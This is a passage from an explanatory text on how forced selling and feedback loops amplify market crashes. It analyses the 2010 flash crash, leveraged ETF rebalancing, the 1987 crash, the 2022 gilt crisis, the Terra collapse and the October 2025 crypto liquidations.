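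Kirilenko and colleagues think the high-frequency traders were often picking off old offers before slower traders could change them. On the earlier days, the high-frequency traders made 55 percent of the last 100 sales to waiting buyers before the best offer to buy fell, but only 15 percent of the first 100 at the new price. Selling just before a price drop uses up the offers to buy at the old price sooner.

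During the crash on 6 May, the market makers' trading pattern changed significantly, and they kept what they had bought until after the pause. The high-frequency traders' pattern hardly changed as prices fell. They sold 2,000 contracts to get back to a small holding, which is routine when buyers are plentiful, but this time a much larger seller was using up the remaining buy orders. A program can therefore contribute to a crash without changing its strategy.

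An earlier draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The published version focuses on the finding that their trading pattern did not change during the crash. The two findings are consistent because the same behaviour does more damage in a thinner market.

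### The dispute over causes

The regulators put most weight on the sell program. CME Group objected that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and that it made less than 5 percent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

Net sales are more informative than total volume, because so much of the volume consists of contracts passing back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of those net sales. Without it, and if nobody else had behaved differently, fundamental buyers would have bought slightly more contracts than fundamental sellers sold.

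CME's 5 percent figure weakens the case for the volume loop, because the program sold less than its 9 percent target at the worst moment. This may be partly because it measured volume a minute late and partly because of the orders it used. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half the program's sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price. Some of these would have gone unfilled as the price fell and then been filled as it rose. At 5 percent, the loop gain in the example with eight trades per contract drops from 0.72 to 0.4. The program still supplied much of the selling, but its acceleration probably mattered less during the steepest fall than you would expect from its instructions.

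In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash. He had used an automated program for spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), the program usually placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the lowest offer. It moved them whenever the price moved, so they stayed visible but almost never led to a trade. Other traders' programs compared the number of buy and sell orders, so Sarao's orders could lead them to predict that prices were about to fall.

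On 6 May, the program ran for more than two hours before the crash and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price (CFTC, 2015). Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May (CFTC, 2016). Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to one year of home detention.

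Sarao admitted manipulation, but that doesn't establish that he caused the crash. Even the criminal complaint alleged only that he contributed to an order imbalance that was one of several causes (reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*). He also used the program on more than 400 days, nearly all of them without a crash.

Aldrich and colleagues tested how much such orders move the price, using data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at the price steps Sarao typically used were associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. In the crash, the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points, roughly 37,000 times as much. When they left out 6 May, the day of the crash, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

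An average over 34 days could miss an effect that appears only when a market is close to collapse. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out that Sarao's orders scared off buyers that afternoon, but they think it highly unlikely that the orders caused the crash. The evidence for the sell program as a cause is much stronger.

Market conditions alone can't explain the crash. Aldrich and colleagues compare 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when traders were also under stress and CME handled a record number of messages. During the same afternoon hour, E-mini prices followed a similar path on both days, except for the sudden collapse and recovery in 2010. A huge sale wasn't enough either, because traders had completed two sell programs at least as large within the previous year. The most convincing explanation combines a large sale that ignored price, a market with few buyers, and intermediaries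 who could hold only a small part of what the program was selling.

### US Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Official inquiries into two later episodes found some of the same ingredients, but no single order like Waddell & Reed's.

On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds shot up and came back down between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. The yield on the ten-year bond, which falls when its price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then recovered, with no news to explain it. A 2015 joint staff report by five US agencies found no single cause. Trading firms that used their own money and mostly automated strategies normally accounted for more than half of volume. As prices became volatile, these firms kept trading but offered smaller amounts, while banks quoted less attractive prices. Volume was again a misleading measure of liquidity, because it was very high even though little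 was on offer near the current price. An unusual amount of it came from firms trading with themselves, often through separate programs.

The pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar in early Asian trading on 7 October 2016, then quickly regained much of the loss. A committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements found several causes. Few people were trading at that hour, and stop-loss orders and sales by banks hedging options added to the fall.

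The trading pause may have had the opposite effect from the one in 2010. CME paused trading in sterling futures, but most trading in the pound takes place elsewhere and continued. The committee found that some dealers relied on the futures price to set their own, and that losing it probably encouraged them to withdraw. In 2010, by contrast, the pause covered the whole E-mini market, and share traders were already following its prices. Pausing only one of several connected markets can therefore remove information that traders elsewhere need, without stopping the selling.

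## When do rebalancing and hedging rules feed a fall in prices?

The fund company in 2010 had decided in advance how much to sell, and only how fast its program sold depended on the market. Other investors follow rules that require them to sell more the further the price falls.

### How much a leveraged fund must trade

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A leveraged ETF is designed to return a multiple of an asset's daily return, such as three times that of the S&P 500. An inverse ETF is designed to return a negative multiple, so it gains when the asset falls. Both use borrowing or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the asset's price). Cheng and Madhavan (2009) set out how much these funds have to trade to deliver their daily multiples in *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds*.

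Suppose a fund has net assets A and a multiple of L, and the asset's return that day is r. The fund starts with an exposure of AL, meaning that it gains or loses as if it owned that much of the asset. By the close, its exposure is AL(1 + r) and its net assets are A(1 + Lr). To offer the same multiple tomorrow, it needs an exposure of L times its new net assets, or AL(1 + Lr). It must trade the difference:

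trade = A × L × (L − 1) × r

For example, a $1 billion fund with a multiple of 3 starts the day with $3 billion of exposure. If the asset drops 5 percent, the fund loses $150 million, which leaves $850 million of net assets and $2.85 billion of exposure. Three times $850 million is $2.55 billion, so the fund sells $300 million.

Inverse funds also sell after a fall, because L × (L − 1) is positive when L is negative. A $1 billion fund with a multiple of −1 has bet $1 billion against the asset. After a 5 percent fall it has $1.05 billion of net assets, but its bet has shrunk to $950 million, so it sells another $100 million. The trades of leveraged and inverse funds therefore add up instead of cancelling out.

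| Multiple | L × (L − 1) | Sale by a $1 billion fund after a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary fund) | 0 | none |
| 2 | 2 | $100 million |
| 3 | 6 | $300 million |
| −1 | 2 | $100 million |
| −2 | 6 | $300 million |
| −3 | 12 | $600 million |

### How the selling multiplies a fall

These sales push the price down, which triggers more sales. Here the loop gain, g, is the further fall that this selling causes for each unit of the fall that triggered it. If bad news lowers a price by 4 percent and g is 0.6, the first round of selling takes off another 2.4 points, the second 1.44 and the third 0.86. The total fall, including the original 4 percent, is 4/(1 − 0.6), or 10 percent. In general, forced selling multiplies a shock by 1/(1 − g), the same factor that applied to the fixed part of a pricing rule.

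The multiplier is 2 when g is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. When g is 1, each round of selling causes another just as large, so the price keeps falling until the sellers have nothing left to sell or a buyer from outside the loop steps in.

For a leveraged fund, g is A × L × (L − 1) multiplied by the price impact of each dollar sold. The $1 billion fund above sells $60 million for each percentage point the asset falls. If a $100 million sale lowers the price by 1 percent, g is 0.6. If it takes a $1 billion sale to do that, g is 0.06 and the fund adds little to the fall. A fund can therefore become dangerous because it grows or because the market becomes less liquid.

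### Portfolio insurance and options dealers

Portfolio insurance limits an investor's losses by selling shares as their prices fall. In one simple version, the investor sets a floor for the portfolio's value and holds shares worth a fixed multiple of the cushion, the amount by which the portfolio exceeds the floor. Suppose a $100 million portfolio has a floor of $80 million and a multiple of 3. The cushion is $20 million, so the investor holds $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall 10 percent, the portfolio drops to $94 million and the cushion to $14 million. The investor now has $54 million in shares but may hold only $42 million, so must sell $12 million. The leveraged-fund formula gives the same answer with the cushion in place of A.

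Options dealers may also have to sell as prices fall. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. A dealer who has sold puts on a million shares loses money when the share price falls, and sells borrowed shares to offset the loss. Suppose that at a share price of $100, the dealer loses 40 cents per share on the puts for each dollar the price falls. The dealer then needs to have sold 400,000 shares. At $95 the puts are more likely to pay out, and the loss might be 55 cents, so the dealer must sell another 150,000. Gamma is the rate at which this hedge changes as the share price moves, and traders describe a dealer who has to sell after a fall as short gamma.

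A dealer who has bought options is long gamma and does the opposite, buying shares after a fall and selling after a rise. This makes g negative. If g is −0.5, the multiplier is 1/1.5, and a 4 percent shock shrinks to about 2.7 percent.

Whether hedging steadies a price therefore depends on which options the dealers' customers buy and sell. Many customers buy puts for protection, which leaves dealers short gamma, while others sell calls to earn income, which leaves dealers long gamma. Advisor Perspectives (2026) gives an example of each from the same summer. Investors had sold many calls on the chipmaker Nvidia, and dealers' hedging offset the effect of leveraged funds. Investors had bought many puts on Micron, another chipmaker, which left dealers short gamma, and dealers' hedging strengthened the day's price movements.

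### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20 percent. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported the following January that portfolio insurers, along with a few mutual funds, had played a large part in the fall by selling regardless of price.

The Brady report estimated that $60–90 billion of shares were under portfolio insurance. The market had fallen about 10 percent between Wednesday and Friday of the previous week. The rules called for the insurers to sell at least $12 billion in response, but they had sold less than $4 billion by Friday's close. That left more than $8 billion to sell on Monday, and other traders who expected these sales sold ahead of them. On Monday the insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures and almost $2 billion of shares.

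Critics doubted that these sales could explain the crash. The economist Richard Roll pointed out that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20 percent that month, including many where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. The insurers' $6 billion in sales was also only about 0.2 percent of the US stock market, which was worth roughly $3 trillion.

In 1990 Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, who had helped to invent portfolio insurance, proposed an explanation for how such small sales could have had such a large effect. Portfolio insurers sell because a rule requires it. Other investors couldn't tell these sales from those of people with bad news about companies, so they lowered their own estimates of what shares were worth, and few of them bought. On this account, the sales would have moved prices much less if insurers had announced them beforehand.

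Roll's comparison is good evidence that something besides portfolio insurance hit markets worldwide. But it is weak evidence about the multiplier, because the insurers could still have amplified a common shock in the United States. They probably deepened the American fall, though nobody has a reliable figure for g that day.

*Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?* (Tuzun, 2013) compares selling by these funds with selling by portfolio insurers in 1987. A 1 percent rise in broad US share indexes made leveraged and inverse funds buy about $1.04 billion of stock, and a 1 percent fall would make them sell a similar amount. The Brady figures imply that portfolio insurers sold about $1.2 billion for each percentage point the market fell in 1987, when it was only a fraction of its 2013 size.

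### 5 February 2018

The inverse funds that collapsed in February 2018 bet against volatility. They tracked futures on the VIX, an index, calculated from option prices, of how much the S&P 500 is expected to move over the next month. The best known, XIV, was technically a debt note issued by Credit Suisse, with a multiple of −1 and about $1.9 billion of assets.

Such a product is in danger when the price of VIX futures rises. With a multiple of −1, XIV needed $380 million of futures purchases for every 10 percent rise, and a doubling in one day would have wiped it out. Funds that promised twice the return on VIX futures also had to buy after a rise.

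On 5 February, the S&P 500 fell 4.1 percent and the VIX rose from about 17 to 37. Most of the products had to rebalance shortly before the futures market set its official closing price at 4:15 p.m. Their purchases raised that price, which increased the amount they had to buy. According to an analysis published that March by the Bank for International Settlements, 115,862 VIX futures were traded in one minute, at 4:08 p.m., about a quarter of the entire market. XIV lost about 96 percent of its value, and Credit Suisse closed it.

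The rebalancing can't explain most of that day's fall in shares, because the stock exchanges closed at 4 p.m., before the heaviest buying. The evidence that it drove up VIX futures is much stronger. The VIX rose far more than it normally does when shares fall that much, according to the BIS analysis. Karamfil Todorov later isolated the part of VIX futures prices that their underlying value could not explain, and found it was closely related to the funds' rebalancing.

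Some investors sued Credit Suisse, alleging that the bank knew its own hedging would destroy XIV. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed the case to proceed.

### The gilt crisis of 2022

UK pension schemes have to make payments for decades, and the present value of those payments rises when interest rates fall. Many schemes hedge this risk with liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy UK government bonds (gilts). An LDI fund is therefore a leveraged bond fund, but it usually lets its leverage drift within limits instead of resetting it every day.

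Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own money and £200 million of debt, and holds £300 million of gilts. If gilts fall by 20 percent, its holding is worth £240 million and its own money shrinks to £40 million, so its leverage rises from 3 to 6. To bring leverage back to 3, the fund can sell £120 million of gilts, as the formula predicts. If the pension schemes put in another £40 million instead, the fund doesn't have to sell anything.

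On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts in its "mini-budget". Gilt prices fell as yields rose by more than one percentage point in four days, according to Bank Underground's *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024). Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*, citing research by the Bank of England economist Gabor Pinter, reports that LDI funds sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks and that three firms made 70 percent of those sales. The spiral stopped when the Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September. By 14 October it had bought £19.3 billion.

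*Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) uses records of individual trades to estimate that forced selling lowered prices by about 10 percent, roughly half of the total decline. Forced selling therefore roughly doubled the original shock's effect on prices, which implies a multiplier of about 2 and a g of about 0.5.

The pension schemes had enough money to prevent much of this selling, but it reached the funds too slowly. The delays did the most damage in pooled LDI funds, which invest for several schemes at once, presumably because a pooled fund's manager has to collect money from many boards of trustees instead of one.

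Bank Underground, the Bank of England staff's blog, attributes the other half of the fall to "likely" effects of fiscal policy. That half could include the effects of anything else that moved gilts that week, possibly including the Bank's announcement on 22 September, the day before the mini-budget, that it would start selling some of the gilts it owned. Even if the mini-budget and the funds each accounted for half the fall, that would not make them equally to blame, because the forced selling would not have started without a shock.

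In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England judged in November that the gilt market had functioned well in recent months. It also warned that hedge funds' borrowing in the market was still high, and that in a severe stress highly leveraged investors could amplify price movements by cutting their positions.

### What happens on ordinary days

Crashes are rare, and each has several possible causes, so ordinary trading days are a better test of whether rebalancing and hedging amplify price moves. Leveraged funds rebalance near the close. If their trades and dealers' hedging move prices, prices should tend to keep moving in the day's direction during the last half hour. That late move should reverse soon afterwards, because these trades don't reflect news about what the asset is worth.

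*Hedging demand and market intraday momentum* (Baltussen, Da and colleagues, 2021) found both patterns in more than 60 futures markets for shares, bonds, commodities and currencies between 1974 and 2020. The reversal took several days. The paper links the intraday momentum to hedging by options market makers and to leveraged ETFs. These ETFs can't explain the early decades, since the first ones in the United States appeared in 2006.

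There are two reasons to think leveraged funds matter less than the formula implies. The first is that their investors often buy after a fall, which replaces some of the money the fund has lost. In the earlier example, the $1 billion fund would not have to sell its $300 million if investors added $100 million that day. In *Do leveraged ETFs really amplify late-day returns and volatility?*, Ivanov and Lenkey (2018) examined US share funds from 2006 to 2014 and found that such flows substantially reduced the need to rebalance, even under severe market stress.

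The other reason is that anyone who knows a leveraged fund's assets and multiple can calculate its trade before the close and prepare to take the other side. Barbon, Beckmeyer and colleagues found in *Liquidity Provision to Leveraged ETFs and Equity Options Rebalancing Flows* that leveraged funds' effect on late-day share prices had shrunk over time as their trades attracted more liquidity, but the effect of options hedging had not. Dealers can choose when to hedge, so other traders find it harder to prepare. This fits Gennotte and Leland's argument that a sale does less damage when others know about it and why it is happening.

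But when a sale is predictable, traders can also sell ahead of it, as some did in 1987. A trader who sells at noon and buys back from the fund at the close makes the fall happen earlier, but not necessarily deeper. A trader who waits until the next day to buy back makes the first day's fall larger, so the fund has to sell more.

Strategies that trade ahead of the close did well in 2026. Advisor Perspectives describes a version that JPMorgan tested, which buys a share once it is 1 percent above the previous close, sells when it falls back, and holds nothing overnight. Among semiconductor shares, such strategies returned about 8.1 percent from April to June, compared with 0.4 percent for a broad US index. This suggests that other traders had not fully absorbed the funds' trades, though one quarter in a volatile industry is weak evidence.

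### Silver and single-stock funds in 2026

Leveraged funds have grown so much that the older evidence may no longer be reliable. According to Herald Corp, they held more than $290 billion worldwide, and the Japanese bank Nomura estimated that they had to trade about $9 billion for every 1 percent move in the market. These figures are consistent with the formula, since they imply an average L × (L − 1) of about 3.1, which is between the values for a double fund (2) and a triple fund (6).

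Silver doubled in price over 2025 and then rose by more than 50 percent in January 2026. In late January it fell by about 30 percent in one day. A double-leveraged fund that started that day with $1 billion would have had to sell $600 million of silver exposure, more than the $400 million it had left in net assets. BIS's *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush* (2026) reports that a measure of the market impact of leveraged funds' rebalancing had doubled over 2025, and concludes that their sales made the fall worse, but doesn't estimate by how much. Several exchanges also raised the collateral they required for futures, which probably forced other investors to sell at the same time.

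South Korea provided a test of the same mechanism on individual companies. On 27 May 2026, 14 leveraged funds and two inverse ones began trading there, each tied to Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix. By 24 June, these two companies made up 55.3 percent of the value of the Kospi, the main Korean share index, according to fnnews (2026). A large fall in either company's shares would therefore pull down the index.

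AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies, notes that trading in the funds' own shares reached about 40 percent of Kospi turnover on peak days. Investors can trade fund shares with each other without the fund trading anything, so most of that turnover is a poor measure of the pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix. The funds' assets are a better measure, and they stayed below 1 percent of the two companies' market value. If both shares fell 12 percent, double funds of that size would have to sell at most 0.24 percent of the companies' value. That is small, but it is about as large as the portfolio insurers' sales were relative to the US market in 1987, and most of the selling would happen near the close.

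AMRO calls the overall evidence mixed but thinks a single-stock fund can add to volatility even when its investors' purchases offset part of its trades. Funds that track a broad index spread their trades over many companies and may have little effect.

On 16 July, Korea's financial regulator suspended new listings of single-stock leveraged products and banned their marketing. It also announced that it would raise the deposit investors need from 10 million won to 30 million, all in cash (FSC, *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products*, 2026). These measures limit how large the funds can grow (A in the formula) but don't change the rebalancing rule. AMRO suggests also spreading the funds' trades over a longer period, which would give buyers more time to respond and so reduce the price impact.

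JPMorgan estimated that leveraged funds in the United States sold a net $150 billion of share exposure through daily rebalancing between early June and 29 July, as technology shares fell. Advisor Perspectives notes that the funds' total assets shrank by about $70 billion from their June peak, which should make their later trades smaller. On 7 July, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2026) that leveraged share funds were still small compared with ordinary ones but could amplify price moves.

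In September, the fund company Defiance ETFs asked US regulators to approve funds that would double the moves of single stocks over a few hours instead of a day, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Wall Street’s Leveraged ETF Push Gets New Twist With Hourly Bets* (2026). These funds would trade more often than daily ones. Suppose a stock falls 5 percent in the morning and recovers completely by the close. A $1 billion fund that doubles the stock's daily moves doesn't need to trade. A fund of the same size that resets at midday sells $100 million at the low and buys back about $95 million at the end of the day.

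## Why does crypto collateral collapse on itself?

Some cryptocurrency systems rest on reflexive collateral, an asset whose value depends on confidence in the system it backs. Doubts about the system lower the value of the collateral, which makes the doubts more justified. When leveraged funds drive a share price down, the company goes on earning profits, so investors outside the loop eventually have a reason to buy. They have much less reason to buy reflexive collateral when its price falls.

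Terra, then the third-largest cryptocurrency network after Bitcoin and Ethereum, collapsed this way in May 2022, losing about $50 billion of market value in three days. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023) reconstructs the collapse from exchange data and from Terra's blockchain, its public record of every transaction.

### A dollar's worth of a falling token

Terra had two main tokens. TerraUSD (UST) was a stablecoin, a token designed to stay at $1. LUNA had a floating price, and its holders could earn a share of the network's fees.

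The largest stablecoins hold assets such as government bonds in reserve, but UST relied on an exchange rule. Anyone could hand in one UST, which the system destroyed, and receive $1 worth of newly created LUNA. They could also exchange $1 worth of LUNA for one new UST.

If UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep two cents. These purchases pushed UST back towards $1, so the rule created negative feedback on UST's price. But every exchange also added to the supply of LUNA, and the cheaper LUNA was, the more it added. Exchanging a million UST would create 20,000 LUNA at a LUNA price of $50, a million at $1 and 100 million at one cent.

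Suppose there are 8 billion UST and 1 billion LUNA, and LUNA trades at $10. In each round, UST holders redeem 1 billion UST for new LUNA. LUNA's total value drops by $2 billion each time, because the redeemers sell their new LUNA and some existing LUNA holders panic and sell too.

| Round | UST outstanding | LUNA's total value | LUNA in existence | LUNA price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | $10 billion | 1.00 billion | $10.00 |
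| 1 | 7 billion | $8 billion | 1.10 billion | $7.27 |
| 2 | 6 billion | $6 billion | 1.24 billion | $4.85 |
| 3 | 5 billion | $4 billion | 1.44 billion | $2.77 |
| 4 | 4 billion | $2 billion | 1.80 billion | $1.11 |

From the third round on, the total supply of LUNA is worth less than the UST it backs. Not every holder can get $1 per UST any more, so each has a reason to cash out before the others, and UST's market price drops below $1. The fifth round creates another 900 million LUNA and leaves the entire supply worthless, with 3 billion UST still outstanding.

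The outcome depends on how much value LUNA loses for each dollar of UST redeemed. The table assumes a loss of $2. If the loss were $1, holders could redeem all 8 billion UST and LUNA would still be worth $2 billion. Every holder can redeem as long as the loss per dollar is smaller than LUNA's total value divided by the amount of UST outstanding, which is $1.25 at the start of this example. A network whose LUNA is worth ten times its UST can survive a much worse panic.

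Liu and co-authors compare UST to debt that its owner can convert into a company's shares. In theory, rational investors would treat all outstanding UST as a claim on LUNA and pay less for LUNA from the start, so redemptions would not affect its price. Judging by discussions on social media, many investors instead valued LUNA with little regard to how much UST existed.

### The run of May 2022

Most people held UST for the interest. Anchor, a lending program on Terra, paid depositors 19.5 percent a year, while similar programs paid 2 to 3 percent on other stablecoins. Terraform Labs, the company behind Terra, subsidised the difference, which cost $6 million a day by April 2022. By May there were 18.5 billion UST, about 12 billion of them in Anchor. LUNA's price had been falling since early April, and on 7 May the total supply of LUNA was worth only about $4 billion more than the total supply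 of UST.

That day two large accounts withdrew about 375 million UST from Anchor. Late in the evening one of them sold 85 million in a single trade, which pushed UST 0.8 percent below $1. The other had moved its UST to a different blockchain earlier but had not sold any. Once the price dropped, it sold 150 million, and the discount reached 2.5 percent. Terraform's trading bots then bought enough UST to narrow the discount to 0.5 percent.

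Terraform and a foundation linked to it spent about $2.5 billion defending UST's price. Late on 9 May, LUNA's total value fell to that of UST. At about the same time, withdrawals sped up and UST fell to 75 cents. Liu and colleagues suggest that holders took the crossing as a signal to leave. One coincidence can't establish that, but UST had also lost its $1 peg in May 2021, when the two values were close.

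Between 7 and 13 May, users exchanged 7.42 billion UST for LUNA. Few were Anchor depositors, who mostly sold their UST on exchanges instead. The two accounts that exchanged the most were smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain). They compared prices on Terra's main exchange with the terms of the exchange rule and profited from the difference, as Terra's designers had intended. Their trades shifted the selling from UST to LUNA. LUNA's supply rose from under 1 billion to 5.89 trillion, and its price fell from $50 to a millionth of a dollar.

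The largest depositors left first. Accounts with more than 10 million UST in Anchor had withdrawn nearly all their UST by the end of 12 May, and lost 26 percent on average. Those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST started leaving almost two days later and lost about 60 percent. Accounts with less than 1,000 UST kept adding to their deposits until 10 May and lost 76 percent. All could see the public ledger, but only some had the means to follow it hour by hour. Harald Uhlig, an economist at the University of Chicago, fitted a model to the crash and found that most holders waited until Terra was quite likely to suspend the exchange of UST for LUNA.

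Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that a single attacker caused the run. The first sellers may have doubted that Anchor could keep paying 19.5 percent.

### How automated liquidation works

Anchor also lent UST against LUNA. By February 2022 it had raised its maximum loan from 50 to 80 percent of the collateral's value, so a smaller fall in LUNA's price was enough to force sales of LUNA.

A crypto lending program often has only a borrower's account number, so it can't call or sue someone who falls behind, as a bank could. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that such systems often can't recover money later, so a rule has to cover the shortfall immediately. The usual rule is automated liquidation, which closes a loan or trade by selling the collateral.

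The earlier trader has $100 of an asset, an $80 loan and a required ratio of 1.25. A price feed reports the market price to the lending program. If the asset drops to $95, the ratio falls below 1.25, and the program lets anyone repay part of the loan in return for collateral at a discount. Whoever repays it usually sells the collateral at once to secure the profit. That sale lowers the market price, the feed reports the lower price, and the next borrower's ratio may fall below the limit.

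The discount makes the sale larger. Without a discount, selling $20 of the asset restores the ratio. If whoever repays the loan receives $1.10 of collateral for each dollar repaid, the trader has to give up about $37 of the asset. A generous discount attracts buyers quickly but also strengthens the loop.

Crypto exchanges apply similar rules to perpetual futures, which are bets on an asset's price that never expire. Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives an example in which a price fall of roughly 10 percent wipes out a trader's stake. The exchange has to close such a position before the stake is gone, or it may have to cover any loss beyond it.

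### Loss spirals, margin spirals and squeezes

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, describes two ways in which borrowing amplifies a fall in prices. In a loss spiral, falling prices wipe out some of the traders' own money, so they sell, and prices fall further. In a margin spiral, lenders respond to a volatile market by demanding more collateral for each dollar they lend, which forces traders to sell even if prices have stopped falling.

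The same trader's $20 sale could be the first step of a loss spiral. The trader now holds $75 of the asset and has put up $15, or 20 percent, of that. If the lender then requires 30 percent, $15 supports only $50 of the asset, so the trader has to sell another $25. Exchanges may have started a margin spiral of this kind in January 2026 when they demanded more collateral for silver futures.

Some stablecoins can also enter a spiral in which the coin's price rises. Borrowers create coins such as Dai by pledging cryptocurrency worth more than the coins they receive, and they must return the coins to get their collateral back. If the collateral loses value, many borrowers need to buy coins at once, and the coin climbs above $1. Suppose a borrower owes 100 coins, and the ether (Ethereum's currency) pledged as collateral is now worth $125. At $1 a coin, the collateral is worth 1.25 times the debt.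 If the coin rises to $1.05, the ratio drops to 1.19 even though the price of ether hasn't changed.

*While Stability Lasts* (Klages-Mundt and Minca, 2020) models these coins and compares the spiral to a short squeeze, in which traders who have sold borrowed shares drive up the price by rushing to buy them back. In the model, a large shock or a loss of confidence can push the coin from a stable regime into an unstable one, where borrowers use up their collateral faster and prices become more volatile, as happened in the March 2020 crypto crash known as Black Thursday.

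Terra's stablecoin, UST, fell below its dollar peg as holders rushed to sell it and found few buyers, whereas Dai rose above its peg because borrowers were competing to buy the Dai they needed to repay their loans.

### 10 October 2025

The largest wave of liquidations on record began on 10 October 2025, when the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). That total counts the full size of the positions, so traders' losses were smaller.

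Most exchanges don't publish enough data for outsiders to study the loop, but Hyperliquid, which runs on a blockchain, publishes every forced trade. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses these records to estimate the loop gain, which is the amount of forced selling that a 1 percent fall in price triggers, multiplied by how far that selling moves the price.

| Period (UTC) | Forced sales on the order book | Forced sales per 1% fall | Price fall per $100 million sold | Loop gain |
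|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | $80 million | $3 million | 1.0% | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | $55 million | $10 million | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 20:50–21:20 | $644 million | $59 million | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | $71 million | $7 million | 2.1% | 0.14 |

A gain of 0.2 would make a fall only about a quarter larger than the original shock, far less than the doubling that researchers estimated for British government bonds in 2022. Garcia Seuma concludes that the crash was mostly one sudden sweep through traders' liquidation prices rather than a growing chain reaction. Nearly 88 percent of the forced selling on Hyperliquid's order book after 20:50 happened within half an hour.

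The estimate for that half hour depends on a surprisingly low price impact, about a third of its level on the calm day before, though other measures in the same study show liquidity getting several times worse during such crashes. The gain would have been about 0.6 with the calm day's price impact, and with the impact of the next 50 minutes it would have been about 1.2, which is enough for the selling to feed on itself.

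Garcia Seuma also stresses that the figure describes only one exchange. A forced sale on Binance, the largest exchange, also lowers prices on Hyperliquid and can trigger liquidations there that lower prices on Binance. The gain of the whole loop could therefore be well above 0.2, but nobody has measured it. According to Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), one reason is that Binance no longer publishes its detailed liquidation records.

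### Closing the winners' positions

Hyperliquid's rules also limited the gain. When a position fails and the order book can't absorb it, a backstop fund takes it over directly. In the worst minute, 21:19, traders were forced out of $641 million of positions. The fund took $576 million of that, and only $64 million reached the order book, where it could push the price down.

If the fund can't carry a failed position either, an exchange can use automatic deleveraging, which closes the position together with a profitable one on the other side. Suppose one trader has bet $10,000 that bitcoin will rise and another has bet $10,000 that it will fall. If the price drops so far that the first trader's stake is gone, the exchange closes both bets at a set price. The second trader keeps the profit made so far but earns nothing from a further fall.

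On 10 October, Hyperliquid closed about $2 billion of positions in this way between 21:16 and 21:21, according to a reconstruction in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). The closures came in waves, starting mainly with small tokens and later reaching bitcoin and ether. Binance and other large exchanges used automatic deleveraging that day too.

Automatic deleveraging dampens the loop on the exchange that uses it, because neither side has to trade on the order book. But it may move the selling elsewhere. Many traders who bet on a fall do so to protect coins they own. If the exchange cancels that bet during a crash, they may sell the coins instead.

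### The price of USDe on Binance

Binance also let customers back their trades with USDe, a token that aims to stay at $1 by combining crypto holdings with futures bets that offset them. During the crash, USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while it stayed close to $1 in other large markets. Because Binance valued collateral at the price on its own market, a trader with 100,000 USDe had only about $65,000 of collateral, although the same tokens would have fetched nearly $100,000 elsewhere. Forced sales of USDe on Binance could then lower the price that Binance used to decide further liquidations.

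The assets behind USDe kept most of their value, so it wasn't reflexive collateral in the way LUNA was. The loop arose because the price feed used prices from only one market. Valuing USDe at its average price across several exchanges, or at the amount its issuer would pay for it, would have prevented the loop.

Binance reimbursed customers $283 million but denied that USDe had caused the crash. It said the wider market had bottomed about 15 minutes before USDe lost its $1 peg. Binance had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Hyperliquid's public records are consistent with it, since the worst minute there was 21:19 and forced selling had largely ended by 21:20. Garcia Seuma's label for the event, a "collateral-depeg cascade", therefore seems to give USDe too much weight. USDe's fall probably caused a second round of losses on Binance, after the tariff news and heavy borrowing had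 caused the first.

Garcia Seuma also treats the reimbursement as an example of what happens on an exchange without a backstop. That comparison is weak because Binance also had automatic deleveraging. The two exchanges differed in how they priced collateral, and a backstop doesn't correct a wrong price.

### Why some shocks stop

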